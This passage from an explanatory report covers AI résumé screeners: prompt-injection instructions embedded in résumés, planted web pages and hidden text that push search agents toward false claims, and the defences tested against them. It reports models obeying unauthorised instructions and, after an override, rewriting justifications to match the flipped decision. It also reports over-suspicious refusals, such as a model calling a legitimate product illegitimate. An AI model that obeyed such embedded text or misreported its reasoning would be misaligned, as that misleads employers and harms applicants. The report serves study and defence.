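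Now suppose the anonymous author had written the same story about a well-known politician. Thousands of pages compete for the politician's name, so the planted page might appear in only 5% of searches. The product falls to 0.007, or about one search in 140. (The retrieval figures are made up for the example.)

An 80% chance of retrieval is plausible for a private person, since the article about Shambaugh reached the first page of Google's results within a day. The combined figure of 11% can be roughly checked against results from Guerra's team, who measured both steps together on the live web. They used topics with almost as little coverage as Harrowell's name and found planted material in 31% of answers. Their figure is higher partly because they counted any appearance of the material, even with a warning. That looser measure may suit hiring better, because a recruiter with 63 other candidates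 might well drop Harrowell over the words "an unverified blog alleges theft".

The second factor probably also differs between the two people, but it is harder to measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining genuine ones. GPT-5.4-mini ran only 1.36 searches per question on average, and Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT models relied on knowledge from training. Both methods require other information about the subject. For a question about password managers, a model still has at least seven genuine search results and a good deal of knowledge from training. For Harrowell, there is a church website and perhaps a professional profile. Neither bears on whether she stole from a former employer, and nobody would have published a denial of an accusation that nobody had heard. The politician has biographies, news coverage and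 a press office.

So the zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not carry over to private people. But rates for private people could also be lower than those in the study, because models may be less likely to accuse someone of a crime than to recommend a supplement. Chen's team also took care to make their planted pages as credible as real search results, and an anonymous blog post may be less credible. Rates varied widely by subject even within the study. Three pages that cited one another succeeded in 66% of cases about consumer technology and 18% of those about finance. Applying the 14.2% figure to accusations against job applicants would therefore be a guess.

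### An audit of hiring models

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested evaluator models on hiring itself, using résumés but no web pages. Their November 2026 audit covers 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. For each job, they had GPT-5.6 write a baseline résumé that met every requirement, then made 14 variants that had one to three required qualifications missing or one to three extra ones added. This gave 210 résumés with an intended order of strength. Human experts who compared pairs of résumés agreed with that order about 80% of the time, so it is reasonable but open to dispute.

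Roy and colleagues had four models with freely downloadable weights judge the résumés: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They tested whether the models could tell strong applicants from weak ones and whether they followed instructions only from people entitled to give them.

For the second question, the researchers embedded instructions in the résumés. Some demanded a favourable result, some claimed an exception that nobody had granted, and some asked the model to accept weaker evidence. Without protection, three of the four models frequently complied. The headline compliance rate of about 96% probably describes the most susceptible models, because an average that high across all four would require every model to comply at least 84% of the time, and only three complied frequently.

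Roy and colleagues then tried four protections. The simplest was a warning, in the employer's instructions to the model, that the résumé was evidence and could not change the rules. The other three kept the warning and also set the résumé apart with boundary markers, a symbol in place of every space, or an encoding that the model had to decode first. At best, protection cut the rate to below 6%. The warning alone stopped every attack on GPT-OSS-120B. Nemotron-3-Ultra, however, kept following the embedded instructions even with a symbol in place of every space, so an employer has to test the model it uses.

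Improper instructions can also come from people inside the company. When a user without authority told the models to waive a requirement and shortlist someone, they complied 65% of the time if their instructions did not restrict what users could change. Explicit rules about permissions reduced this to 6%, and also marking the user's text reduced it to about 1%. Three of the four models still obeyed authorised users every time, which matters because a model that refused all such requests would block legitimate exceptions.

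A recruiter who sees only the altered assessment may not notice that an instruction has worked, because the model still generates reasons for its decision. The researchers compared 2,191 pairs of assessments, one with an attempted override and one without. In all 93 pairs where the decision flipped as the attacker wanted, the justification had a new fault. In one example, the model marked requirements as met that it had earlier marked as unmet, and generated explanations to match.

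Even without an attack, the models had mixed success at telling strong applicants from weak ones. Scores out of 100 worked fairly well. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, average scores fell in at least 13 of the 14 jobs for every model. Decisions to shortlist or reject were much less sensitive to differences between applicants. For the software job, MiniMax-M3's average score dropped from 72.0 to 59.5 after the removals, yet it shortlisted the weakened résumé every time. Scores also weren't comparable across models. The cutoff that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

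The order in which applicants were presented affected comparisons between them. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. Names made no statistically significant difference in the tests with Indian surnames. In a parallel test with names common among American ethnic groups, three models again showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 between groups. It gave one surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. The researchers' summary reports little or no bias in any of the models, which understates the bias found in Nemotron-3-Ultra.

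### Why a false claim gets past these protections

The protections in Roy's audit all enforce the same rule, that the model may use a résumé as information but may not follow instructions in it. A false claim doesn't break this rule. The page about Harrowell contains what looks like evidence, without any instructions, and the employer asked the model to weigh evidence. The model could follow the warning perfectly, treat the page only as information about the candidate, and still mark her down for theft.

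A comparison within Chen's study supports this. The researchers hid text that only software would pick up in pages that looked neutral to a human reader. In one version the hidden text was an instruction to the agent, and in the other it was an invented research finding, with everything else the same. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the brand in one of 44 cases with the instruction and in eight of 44 with the finding. Averaged over all 13 models, the rates were 0.3% and 2.4%. Visible false evidence produced much higher endorsement rates, from 14% to 37% for the three conditions in the table.

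DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was tested in both studies, often obeyed instructions in unprotected résumés but never obeyed the hidden instructions in web pages. This may be because of how the model received the text. Roy's team put the résumé in the same message as the user's request, whereas Chen's agents received web pages as the output of a search tool, which developers may have trained models to distrust. If so, an employer-built screener that pastes web text straight into its main prompt could be vulnerable to hidden instructions that the search agent didn't obey. The model still endorsed false claims in 31.8% of cases when three planted pages cited one another.

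### Defences against planted claims

Chen and colleagues tried two defences on three of the more vulnerable models. For the first, they instructed the agent to rank sources by reliability, look for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat all web text as potentially hostile. They drew these instructions from the guidance of OWASP, which publishes advice on software security. Endorsements fell from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash.

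These instructions would probably help Harrowell, since only one page accuses her. They help less against an adversary who publishes several pages, because the extra pages supply the corroboration the agent has been told to look for. On Gemini 3 Flash, three pages that cited one another succeeded in 68.2% of cases with the instructions and 65.9% without them.

The second defence was to run the models inside OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh, with close to its standard settings. Gemini 3 Flash became slightly less resistant overall, while the two other models became more resistant. When a single page posed as an authority, Gemini's endorsement rate rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. The researchers did not establish which part of the software was responsible. A vendor that tests its screener on one model and then switches to a cheaper one can't assume that the same defence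 will still work.

Asking a model to check its own work is also a weak safeguard. On questions about consumer technology, models that had endorsed a false claim rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while an outside model with no information about the attack rated the same answers at 0.30.

Chen and colleagues think the remedy is to change the system's design more than its instructions. They recommend software that records where each claim came from, tests whether apparently separate sources are independent, and follows citations back to their origin. In Harrowell's case, such software would trace the theft accusation to one anonymous page, with no court record or news report behind it. The employer could then require that an accusation have an identifiable source before it lowers a score. This rule seems sensible, but the study did not test it, and a determined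 enemy could sign the page with an invented name.

A model can also be too suspicious. In a separate test, Chen's team asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, giving it real search results with no planted pages. In eight cases out of ten, it denied that OpenClaw or its system of add-ons was legitimate. A screener that reacted this way to unfamiliar names might dismiss a small firm where an applicant really had worked.

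A cheaper defence is to limit how the screener uses the web. An employer can restrict searches to confirming what the applicant has claimed, keep everything else out of the score, and have a person open the source before any accusation counts. This loses some true warnings along with the false ones. It also gives up some of the saving in recruiters' time that made the tool attractive.

### The missing experiment

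Neither Chen's study nor Roy's gave a hiring model false web pages about a named applicant. Chen's agents recommended products, and Roy's evaluators scored candidates without reading anything a stranger had written about them. The endorsement rate in the example of Harrowell's 20 applications therefore comes from questions about supplements and password managers.

Researchers could combine the two designs fairly easily. They would attach invented names to résumés of known relative strength and give each evaluator model a set of ordinary-looking search results about each applicant. For half the applicants, one result would contain a false accusation. Researchers could then compare the resulting drop in score with the drop for a missing qualification. MiniMax-M3 took off 12.5 points when a software engineer lacked three required skills, and it would be useful to know whether an accusation in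 one anonymous blog post would lower a score by more than that.

The same experiment could show whether a model's score reflects the caveats in its written evaluation. The model might write that an allegation is unverified and deduct points for it anyway. The experiment could also vary how many other pages mention the applicant, to test whether people with little online presence are easier to smear. If recruiters took part, the researchers could count how many opened the source before rejecting someone.

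## The experiment on models that prefer AI-written résumés

GPT-5.6 wrote every résumé in Roy's audit, so the audit couldn't show whether evaluator models treat people's own writing differently. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for self-preference, a model's tendency to rate text it generated above equivalent text by people or by other models. They report a strong self-preference in most large models, and estimate that applicants who write with the same model the employer uses are 23% to 60% more likely to reach a shortlist. If they are right, an applicant like Harrowell who writes her own résumé may be at a disadvantage before any search agent looks her up.

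### The résumés and the judgements

Xu and colleagues began with 2,484 real résumés from the website LiveCareer, written before generative AI spread, and kept the 2,245 that had a usable summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. They removed each summary, gave the rest of the résumé to a model and asked for a new summary of 30 to 80 words, leaving the jobs, dates and skills unchanged. They did this with nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.

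Each model then acted as the evaluator, comparing two versions of the same applicant's résumé in random order, one with a summary the model had written and one with the applicant's own. It had to pick the stronger one by answering "A" or "B", with no job description and no option to declare a tie. A model with a slight but steady preference could therefore choose its own version nearly every time. The results measure how consistently a model prefers one text, not how strongly.

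The larger models chose their own summaries more than 96% of the time, but some of those summaries may have been better. The applicants' summaries ranged from 3 words to 1,216. One applicant wrote mainly about a "friendly and outgoing attitude" and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4o's replacement, which a human recruiter might well have preferred too, listed a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher and nursing aide, all taken from elsewhere in the résumé.

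### Controlling for quality

In one of two attempts to separate bias from quality, Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people online to compare summaries, 30 pairs for each combination of authors. Where these people judged the applicant's summary to be as good or better, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B still chose their own every time. However, this result rests on at most 30 pairs per model.

The other method was a statistical model covering all 2,245 pairs:

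log(p / (1 − p)) = β + differences in measured quality

Here p is the probability that the evaluator picks its own summary. The quality measures include length, vocabulary, tone, punctuation and how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé. The coefficient β captures whatever preference remains once these are equal. The bias is then the chance of picking its own text minus the chance of picking the other:

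bias = e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

Suppose β is 1.386. Then e^β is 4, so the model picks its own summary in 80 of 100 evenly matched pairs and the applicant's in 20. The bias is the difference between those shares, 60%. A model that chose at random would have a bias of zero. The 67% to 82% range in the paper's abstract is the same kind of difference, so the models picked their own text in about 83% to 91% of evenly matched pairs.

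The table applies the formula to the paper's coefficients. The last column comes from an additional test in which the models only polished the applicant's own summary and were told not to add or remove anything.

| Evaluator model | Bias towards its own new summary | Bias towards its own polished version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 78% | 47% |
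| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 26% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 12% | 3% |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B | −1% | −6% |

The abstract's range covers only the top six models. The figures also change with the choice of controls. Another version of the same analysis puts GPT-4o at 88%. Xu and colleagues gave the range as 68% to 92% in a short conference abstract of the study.

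The polishing test is fairer because it keeps the applicant's facts. The quality measures don't capture how useful a summary is to an employer. For example, a summary that mentions a degree could match one that mentions a friendly attitude on length, tone and punctuation. When GPT-4o had to keep the facts, its bias fell from 82% to 49%, so much of its apparent preference for its own writing was probably a preference for better-chosen facts. At 49%, it still picked the polished version about three times in four. The bias of LLaMA 3.3-70B and GPT-4-turbo changed much less.

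### When both summaries come from models

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B compare their own summaries with one another's, and the results were much more mixed. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summaries over LLaMA's 84% of the time and over GPT-4o's 64% of the time. GPT-4o chose its own over LLaMA's 73% of the time, but over DeepSeek's 31% of the time. LLaMA also preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. After the statistical controls, only DeepSeek-V3 still significantly favoured its own summaries, with biases of about 9% against GPT-4o and 14% against LLaMA, while GPT-4o still favoured DeepSeek's.

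The polished versions fit self-preference even less well. GPT-4o's text lost all four of its comparisons, including the two that GPT-4o judged. All three judges may have favored a more forceful style, whichever model produced it. In the paper's sample summary, the applicant hoped to "contribute to company success", and GPT-4o kept those words. LLaMA 3.3-70B changed them to "driving company success" and DeepSeek-V3 to "drive organizational success", and both of those rewrites opened with "Results-driven professional". This is only one example, but it also shows that polishing can strengthen a claim despite instructions not to.

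A little self-preference seems to remain. When LLaMA and DeepSeek-V3 compared their own polished summaries with each other's, each favoured its own, by 6% and 8%. A preference common to both models can't explain this, because they made opposite choices between the same two sets of summaries.

### From a bias to a place on the shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with 30 rounds in each. For each round they drew five applicants and entered each one twice, once with the applicant's own summary and once with one written by the evaluator. The evaluator had to choose four of the ten summaries, so an unbiased evaluator would shortlist two of each kind, or 40%.

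The researchers found that the evaluator's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, but they did not say whether these figures are ratios between the two shortlist rates or gaps in percentage points. The two rates have to average 40%, since each group makes up half the pool. For a ratio of 1.23, the applicants' rate h has to satisfy h + 1.23h = 80%, so h is about 36%.

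| Meaning of the figure | Shortlist rate with the evaluator's summary | Shortlist rate with the applicant's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 23% higher rate | 44% | 36% |
| 60% higher rate | 49% | 31% |
| 23 points higher | 51.5% | 28.5% |
| 60 points higher | 70% | 10% |

The words would ordinarily mean a ratio. But elsewhere the paper measures bias as the difference between two selection rates, so the researchers may have calculated a difference here too. Applicants at the upper end would have either a 31% or a 10% chance of an interview, depending on which reading is right.

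Sales and accounting had some of the largest effects, which is bad news for a payroll manager, and agriculture and the automobile trade had some of the smallest. However, the simulated evaluator read only summaries. A real one would normally see the work history too, and twenty years of running payroll should count for more than the wording of a summary. The simulation also assumed that half the applicants had used the same model as the employer. The advantage of using AI would shrink as more applicants used it, though the few who still wrote their own summaries might do worse.

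### Recognition, better prose or a shared taste

Xu and colleagues suggest that models favour their own text because they can recognise it. They cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that models better at identifying their own news summaries also favoured them more. But Xu's team did not test recognition. They also did not have GPT-4o choose between an applicant's summary and one by DeepSeek. If it had favoured DeepSeek's text as often as its own, recognition could hardly have been the reason.

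Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had made this comparison outside hiring. Five models each described 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and the same models then chose between each AI description and a human one. Żatuchin (October 2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the data to see whether models were more likely to choose an AI description if they had written it themselves. On products, the models chose the AI description 78.8% of the time when it was their own and 77.5% when another model had written it. Across all three categories, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data were sufficient to detect a five-point advantage fairly reliably, but not one of two or three points.

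The models' shared preference for AI text was much clearer. Every model favored GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. Better prose therefore doesn't fully explain the models' choices, unless they judge prose by a different standard than people do. It may explain part of the résumé result, since people also reward polish. Xu and colleagues cite research by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which algorithmic help with writing résumés made applicants more likely to be hired.

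The evidence for recognition has also weakened. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, re-ran four earlier studies of self-preference, including the one by Panickssery's team. For questions on which a judge model had given an inferior answer, they compared its chance of voting for that answer with its chance of voting for an equally inferior answer by another model. If the two chances were about the same, the model was probably just a poor judge of those questions. On average, poor judging explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference. With the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for their own inferior summary than for another model's. Some self-preference remained after this comparison, mostly in larger models. On a general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B was 19 percentage points more likely to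 vote for its own wrong answers than for another model's.

Familiarity may be one reason models share preferences. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues showing that model judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Models trained on similar data can probably predict one another's phrasing easily. The literature review in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites findings that judges favour models that behave like them and models from their own family.

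Shared taste therefore best explains most of the gap between human and AI summaries. Better-chosen facts also contribute in Xu's main test, and true self-preference adds little. On this reading, almost any good model would help an applicant, whichever one the employer uses, so lacking the "right" AI tool matters less than Xu and colleagues fear. Applicants who write without AI are still at a disadvantage, which could raise a question under discrimination law, for instance if older applicants used AI less.

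### Newer models

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated Xu's comparison of human and AI summaries with the leading models of 2026. Two studies from 2026 come close.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used Claude and Gemini to generate pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. Claude was no better at judging the résumés it had written. When the candidates differed by one qualification, it picked the stronger one in 87% of the pairs written by Claude and 93% of those written by Gemini. These figures measure Claude's accuracy, not whose writing it prefers.

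Castleman and colleagues also let the models call a tie. When two résumés for a software job gave the same qualifications in different words, GPT-5 called a tie 98% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 95% of the time. LLaMA 3.3-70B, which had a bias of 79% in Xu's forced-choice test, called a tie in 96% of cases. Both résumés in these pairs were AI-written, so the test can't show how the models would treat human-written ones. But the results suggest that banning ties makes small preferences look much larger. Allowing ties also has a drawback, because LLaMA 3.3-70B called them so often that it picked the better candidate in only about half of the pairs that differed by one qualification.

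Many screeners score applicants one at a time, and wording matters there too. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created 102 fictional candidates and presented each in several ways, using a program to check that the required facts survived. The new presentations included AI-polished prose, padding, paragraphs instead of bullet points, and the kind of jumbled layout that comes from converting a file. In the six small models they tested, these changes altered 29% to 46% of comparisons between candidates. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, AI polish altered 40% and jumbled layout 47%.

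Chen and Xiao's test shows that a small model may be reacting to presentation in general. It doesn't show that polish helps, because a change in the test could favour either candidate. Harrowell could lose a place because her software exported the file badly, and an audit that looked only for a preference for AI text would miss this.

### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of reducing the bias. In the first, they told the evaluator not to "consider or infer" whether a person or an AI had written the résumé, and to focus on the quality of the content. In the second, they combined the evaluator's vote with those of LLaMA 3.2-1B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, the two small models with almost no bias of their own.

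| Evaluator model | Bias before | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 48% | 32% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 84% | 24% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 58% | 34% |

These figures work out to reductions of 26% to 71% for the instruction and 56% to 69% for the vote, but the paper's introduction gives a range of 17% to 63%.

The instruction is worth adding because it takes almost no effort. Its effect doesn't show that recognition caused the bias, because the instruction also told the model to concentrate on content, which could equally weaken a general preference for AI style. Telling the model who wrote each text would be riskier. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels bias model judges in both directions.

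The vote is less impressive than it looks. Suppose the two small models simply tossed coins. The evaluator would then get its way unless both coins went against it, which happens a quarter of the time. If GPT-4o picks its own summary in 94% of pairs, the panel picks it in

0.94 × 0.75 + 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.72

or 72% of pairs, so the bias is 72% − 28% = 44%. Coin tosses alone would cut GPT-4o's bias from 88% to 44%, and the real panel reached 32%. But coin tosses dilute good judgement as much as bad. An evaluator that found the better of two candidates 90% of the time would do so only 70% of the time on such a panel.

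The small models may be little better than chance at identifying the stronger candidate. When Chen and Xiao tested LLaMA 3.2-3B, it scored the stronger candidate higher in only 55% of pairs. Xu and colleagues measured how much bias remained after the vote, but not whether the panel still chose good candidates. An employer should check that before adopting the panel.

Removing differences in style before the evaluator reads the résumés seems more promising. Żatuchin describes a study in which rewriting both answers in a single style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Filatova and colleagues' screener already does something similar by putting each résumé into a fixed template of education, jobs and skills. The template also discards whatever a well-written paragraph might reveal about an applicant, though for a payroll manager that is probably not much.

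### Whether the preference extends to web pages

A web-reading screener could favour AI-written pages in several ways. The search engine might rank them higher, the evaluator might rate an applicant more highly if an AI wrote their website, or the evaluator might be more likely to accept an accusation if an AI wrote it. A preference for a writing style would directly explain only the second effect. A model can prefer how a page is written without accepting its claims, which should be judged on the evidence.

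Evidence is mixed on whether search systems favour AI-written pages. Many use neural retrievers, which rank pages by how closely their meaning matches the query. Earlier research found that these retrievers favoured AI-written passages over human ones with the same meaning. According to *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), the preference isn't inherent to these models. Before its final training, the retriever E5 strongly favoured AI text on scientific claims and human text on everyday questions. Afterwards, it favoured AI text on both. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that if relevant passages in the training data share superficial features with AI text, the retriever learns to favour those features. None of this work involved searches for people. In a search for "Denise Harrowell",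 whether a page contains her name probably matters far more than its style.

An AI-written personal website could well help an applicant. Such a site is a sales pitch, much like the product descriptions in Laurito's experiment, where models preferred the AI-written versions. No study seems to have tested this effect on applicants, and it would have little chance of influencing a screener that uses the web only to verify claims.

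The closest evidence on accusations comes from *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan et al., 2024). It tested models on factual questions with two conflicting passages, one from Wikipedia and one written by a model, only one of which led to the right answer. When only the Wikipedia passage was right, GPT-4 answered correctly about 18% of the time, although it had answered every one of those questions correctly from that passage alone. The models clearly followed false AI-written text over true human-written text.

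Style may have had little to do with the effect, which Tan and colleagues attribute mainly to two other features. The AI passages stuck closer to the wording of the question, and they were complete, while the Wikipedia passages were often fragments of longer articles. Żatuchin adds that a passage written by a model tends to repeat information the model already has, which can't be true of an accusation against a stranger. But the person who planted the page about Harrowell could easily copy the first two features by writing a short, complete page titled "Why did Denise Harrowell leave her payroll job?". An AI tool would make this quicker, but a person could do it just as well by hand.

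Even a model that distrusts an accusation may act on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices, such as requests for payments or passwords. The models first rated how credible each notice was, and then a user asked them to act on it. Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on 27% of the notices it had rated untrustworthy, and Qwen3-14B on 99%. A screener could similarly describe the theft story as unverified and still raise Harrowell's risk score. The comparison is loose, because the users in the experiment directly requested the harmful action, whereas a recruiter wouldn't ask a model to hold an unverified rumour against somebody.

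A warning about misinformation reduced the share of all false notices on which Gemini took harmful action from 29% to 7%, but also reduced its completion of legitimate requests from 89% to 48%. A screener given such a warning might ignore the planted page but also disregard a genuine professional licence.

Kanaan and colleagues also found that models were worse at telling AI-written stories from genuine information than at telling debunked claims from credible news. On a seven-point scale, the average difference in credibility was about 0.4 to 0.6 for the AI-written stories and more than 2 for the debunked claims. When the researchers checked 150 of the AI-written stories, they found that 114 were true and none was verifiably false. The models therefore had good reason to find most of them credible, and the smaller difference doesn't show that AI makes lies more believable.

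There seems to be no direct test of whether models are more likely to treat an accusation against a named person as true when an AI wrote it, and no direct evidence for Shambaugh's worry that a model might side with another AI. A fair test would give a model the same accusation in human and AI prose, with identical facts and sources. Otherwise the AI version could easily be more convincing just because it had more detail. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), five rounds of refinement lengthened pieces of fabricated evidence from an average of 23 words to 52, and raised the share that cited a source from under 1% to 28%. The anonymous author could likewise use a model to add a date, an audit and a named witness to the story about Harrowell, which would make the page more convincing to a human recruiter too.

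## Earlier consumer-reporting cases about online profiles

If an employer turns Harrowell down because of the theft story, the Fair Credit Reporting Act could entitle her to a notice, a look at her file and a chance to dispute its contents. She has those rights only if the employer relied on a consumer report from a consumer reporting agency. Congress defined both terms in 1970, and since 2011 regulators and courts have had to apply them to companies that collect material about people online.

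### The two definitions

Title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Commerce and Trade*, defines "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" in terms of each other. A consumer report has to come from a consumer reporting agency, which is a business that handles information in order to supply consumer reports. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff deal with this circularity by reading the two definitions together in *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, their 2011 summary of how they interpret the law. The summary doesn't bind courts, but judges can treat it as persuasive.

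The sender of the report must regularly assemble (gather) or evaluate (judge) information about people. A company that answers a single enquiry about a former worker doesn't do this regularly, and a courier who delivers records without knowing their contents does neither. If a former employer gives Harrowell a bad reference, that isn't a consumer report either, because the act excludes reports of the sender's own dealings with a person. But if a screening firm collects the same reference and passes it on, the exclusion doesn't apply, since the firm never employed her.

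The information must bear on a person's credit, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. This requirement is usually easy to meet. Courts have counted former addresses and the names of past employers, and an accusation of theft bears on character. Information can qualify even if it was already public. For example, FTC staff treat a private investigator who compiles court records for employers as a consumer reporting agency.

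The information must also be linked to a decision about whether to hire, promote or retain the person. It is enough that somebody uses it as a factor in that decision, that the sender expects such a use, or that the sender collected it partly for that purpose. Finally, the business must work for fees or dues, or on a cooperative non-profit basis, and must supply its reports to third parties.

### Social Intelligence and Spokeo

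Social Intelligence launched in 2010 to search social media for information about job applicants on behalf of employers. According to MediaPost's *FTC*, the company said it reported only what the employer had defined as objectionable, such as racist remarks, explicit photographs and illegal activity. After FTC staff investigated, associate director Maneesha Mithal (2011) set out their view in a letter, *Social Intelligence Corporation*. Staff considered the company a consumer reporting agency because it assembled or evaluated information that employers used to decide who was eligible for a job, and they said it therefore had to take reasonable steps to make its social media reports as accurate as possible.

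This case was easy because the company's whole business was selling reports on applicants to employers. Fama's background-check reports fit the definition for the same reason. Mithal closed the investigation after considering the company's compliance policies, but added that closing it was not a finding that the company had obeyed the law.

Spokeo was a harder case because the public could use its people-search site for many purposes. It merged data from what it called "hundreds of online and offline sources" into profiles, with headings such as hobbies, ethnicity and religion. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction and Other Relief* (2012), filed for the FTC, government lawyers focused on how Spokeo had sold these profiles. Spokeo had bought thousands of advertising keywords, including terms about applicant screening. It had a tab for recruiters on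 its home page, urged them to "Explore Beyond the Resume", and offered special subscriptions to human-resources customers. The lawyers argued that Spokeo therefore expected employers to use the profiles in hiring, and that the profiles were consumer reports.

Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle and admitted nothing. The FTC described the case as its first about the sale of internet and social media data for employment screening. PIRG's *Spokeo to pay $800,000 in FTC settlement* quotes Spokeo's reply on its blog that it had never intended to act as a consumer reporting agency. Because the case settled, no judge had to rule on the dispute.

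### Why the claim against LinkedIn failed

Tracee Sweet applied for a hospitality job through LinkedIn. The employer told her she would be hired, then changed its mind after checking references, although she had not supplied any. She and three others sued LinkedIn over Reference Search, a feature that showed paying subscribers which people in their network had worked at the same company as an applicant at the same time.

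In *Sweet et al v. Linkedin Corporation* (2015), Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal dismissed the complaint for four reasons. Two concerned the applicant's employment history, which also appeared in the results. Members had given LinkedIn this history themselves, so Grewal thought it fell under the exclusion for a company's own dealings with a person. He also found that LinkedIn had gathered it to help members share their careers, as they wanted, and not to make consumer reports.

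The other two reasons concerned the list of possible references. The plaintiffs argued that a name on the list could reflect on the applicant, as Bernard Madoff's might for someone seeking work in finance. Grewal answered that the list described other people and didn't show that the applicant knew them. He also reasoned that LinkedIn didn't expect employers to judge an applicant by the list. LinkedIn marketed the feature as a way to find people who could give feedback. An employer might use a telephone directory the same way without turning it into a consumer report.

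The use of the exclusion is open to doubt. FTC staff had written that a bank reporting what a customer put on a loan application was not reporting its own dealings with that customer. Grewal distinguished the two situations because LinkedIn members provide their details for publication, while loan applicants do not. Even if he was right, his reasoning would not help a screener that repeats the page about Harrowell. She didn't write the page or ask anyone to share it, it is about her, and the screener's summary is itself the feedback the employer acts on.

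Marketing only partly explains why Spokeo had to pay and LinkedIn did not. LinkedIn had invited employers to "get the real story on any candidate", which is close to Spokeo's slogan. The bigger difference is that Spokeo sold information about the applicant that it had taken from elsewhere, while LinkedIn returned what the applicant had posted and pointed to people the employer could call. Spokeo's settlement also carries less legal weight than Grewal's ruling for LinkedIn on a contested motion, though other judges need not follow that ruling. Grewal left the plaintiffs free to file a new complaint, as the National Law Review noted.

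### When an error counts as an injury

To sue for damages in federal court, a person needs a concrete injury as well as a legal violation. Thomas Robins tested this requirement in a suit against the site Spokeo. According to Fortune (2016), the site wrongly described Robins, then 29, as affluent, married, in his fifties and holding a graduate degree. The law firm ZwillGen adds that the profile included a photograph of someone else. Robins said the errors had damaged his job prospects.

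In May 2016 the Supreme Court voted 6–2 to send the case back because the lower court had not considered whether the harm was concrete. Justice Samuel Alito gave a wrong zip code as an example of an error unlikely to hurt anybody. In August 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Robins. Spokeo reprinted the opinion, by Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain, in the *Appendices* (O'Scannlain, 2017) to its next petition to the Supreme Court. The judges concluded that Congress had written the rules to protect a real interest, and that the violations Robins alleged had harmed that interest or created a material risk of harm.

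Most of Spokeo's errors flattered Robins. Foley & Lardner's *On Remand From Supreme Court in Spokeo, Ninth Circuit Holds FCRA Violation* explains that the judges thought employers could care about such details even when the errors were flattering. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had suggested in her 2016 dissent that an employer might think Robins overqualified or assume that his family would keep him from moving. *On Remand, Ninth Circuit Says Robins Satisfied Article III Standing*, on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that if flattering errors are enough for standing, it is hard to think of an error that would not be enough.

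Other rulings were stricter. In *Dreher*, another appeals court required the plaintiff to show that the error had harmed him, according to LexBlog. In *Dutta v State Farm* (2018), the Ninth Circuit itself ruled against a job applicant who complained about how an employer had used his credit report. The court agreed that the rule protected a real interest, but found that he hadn't shown that the violation harmed him.

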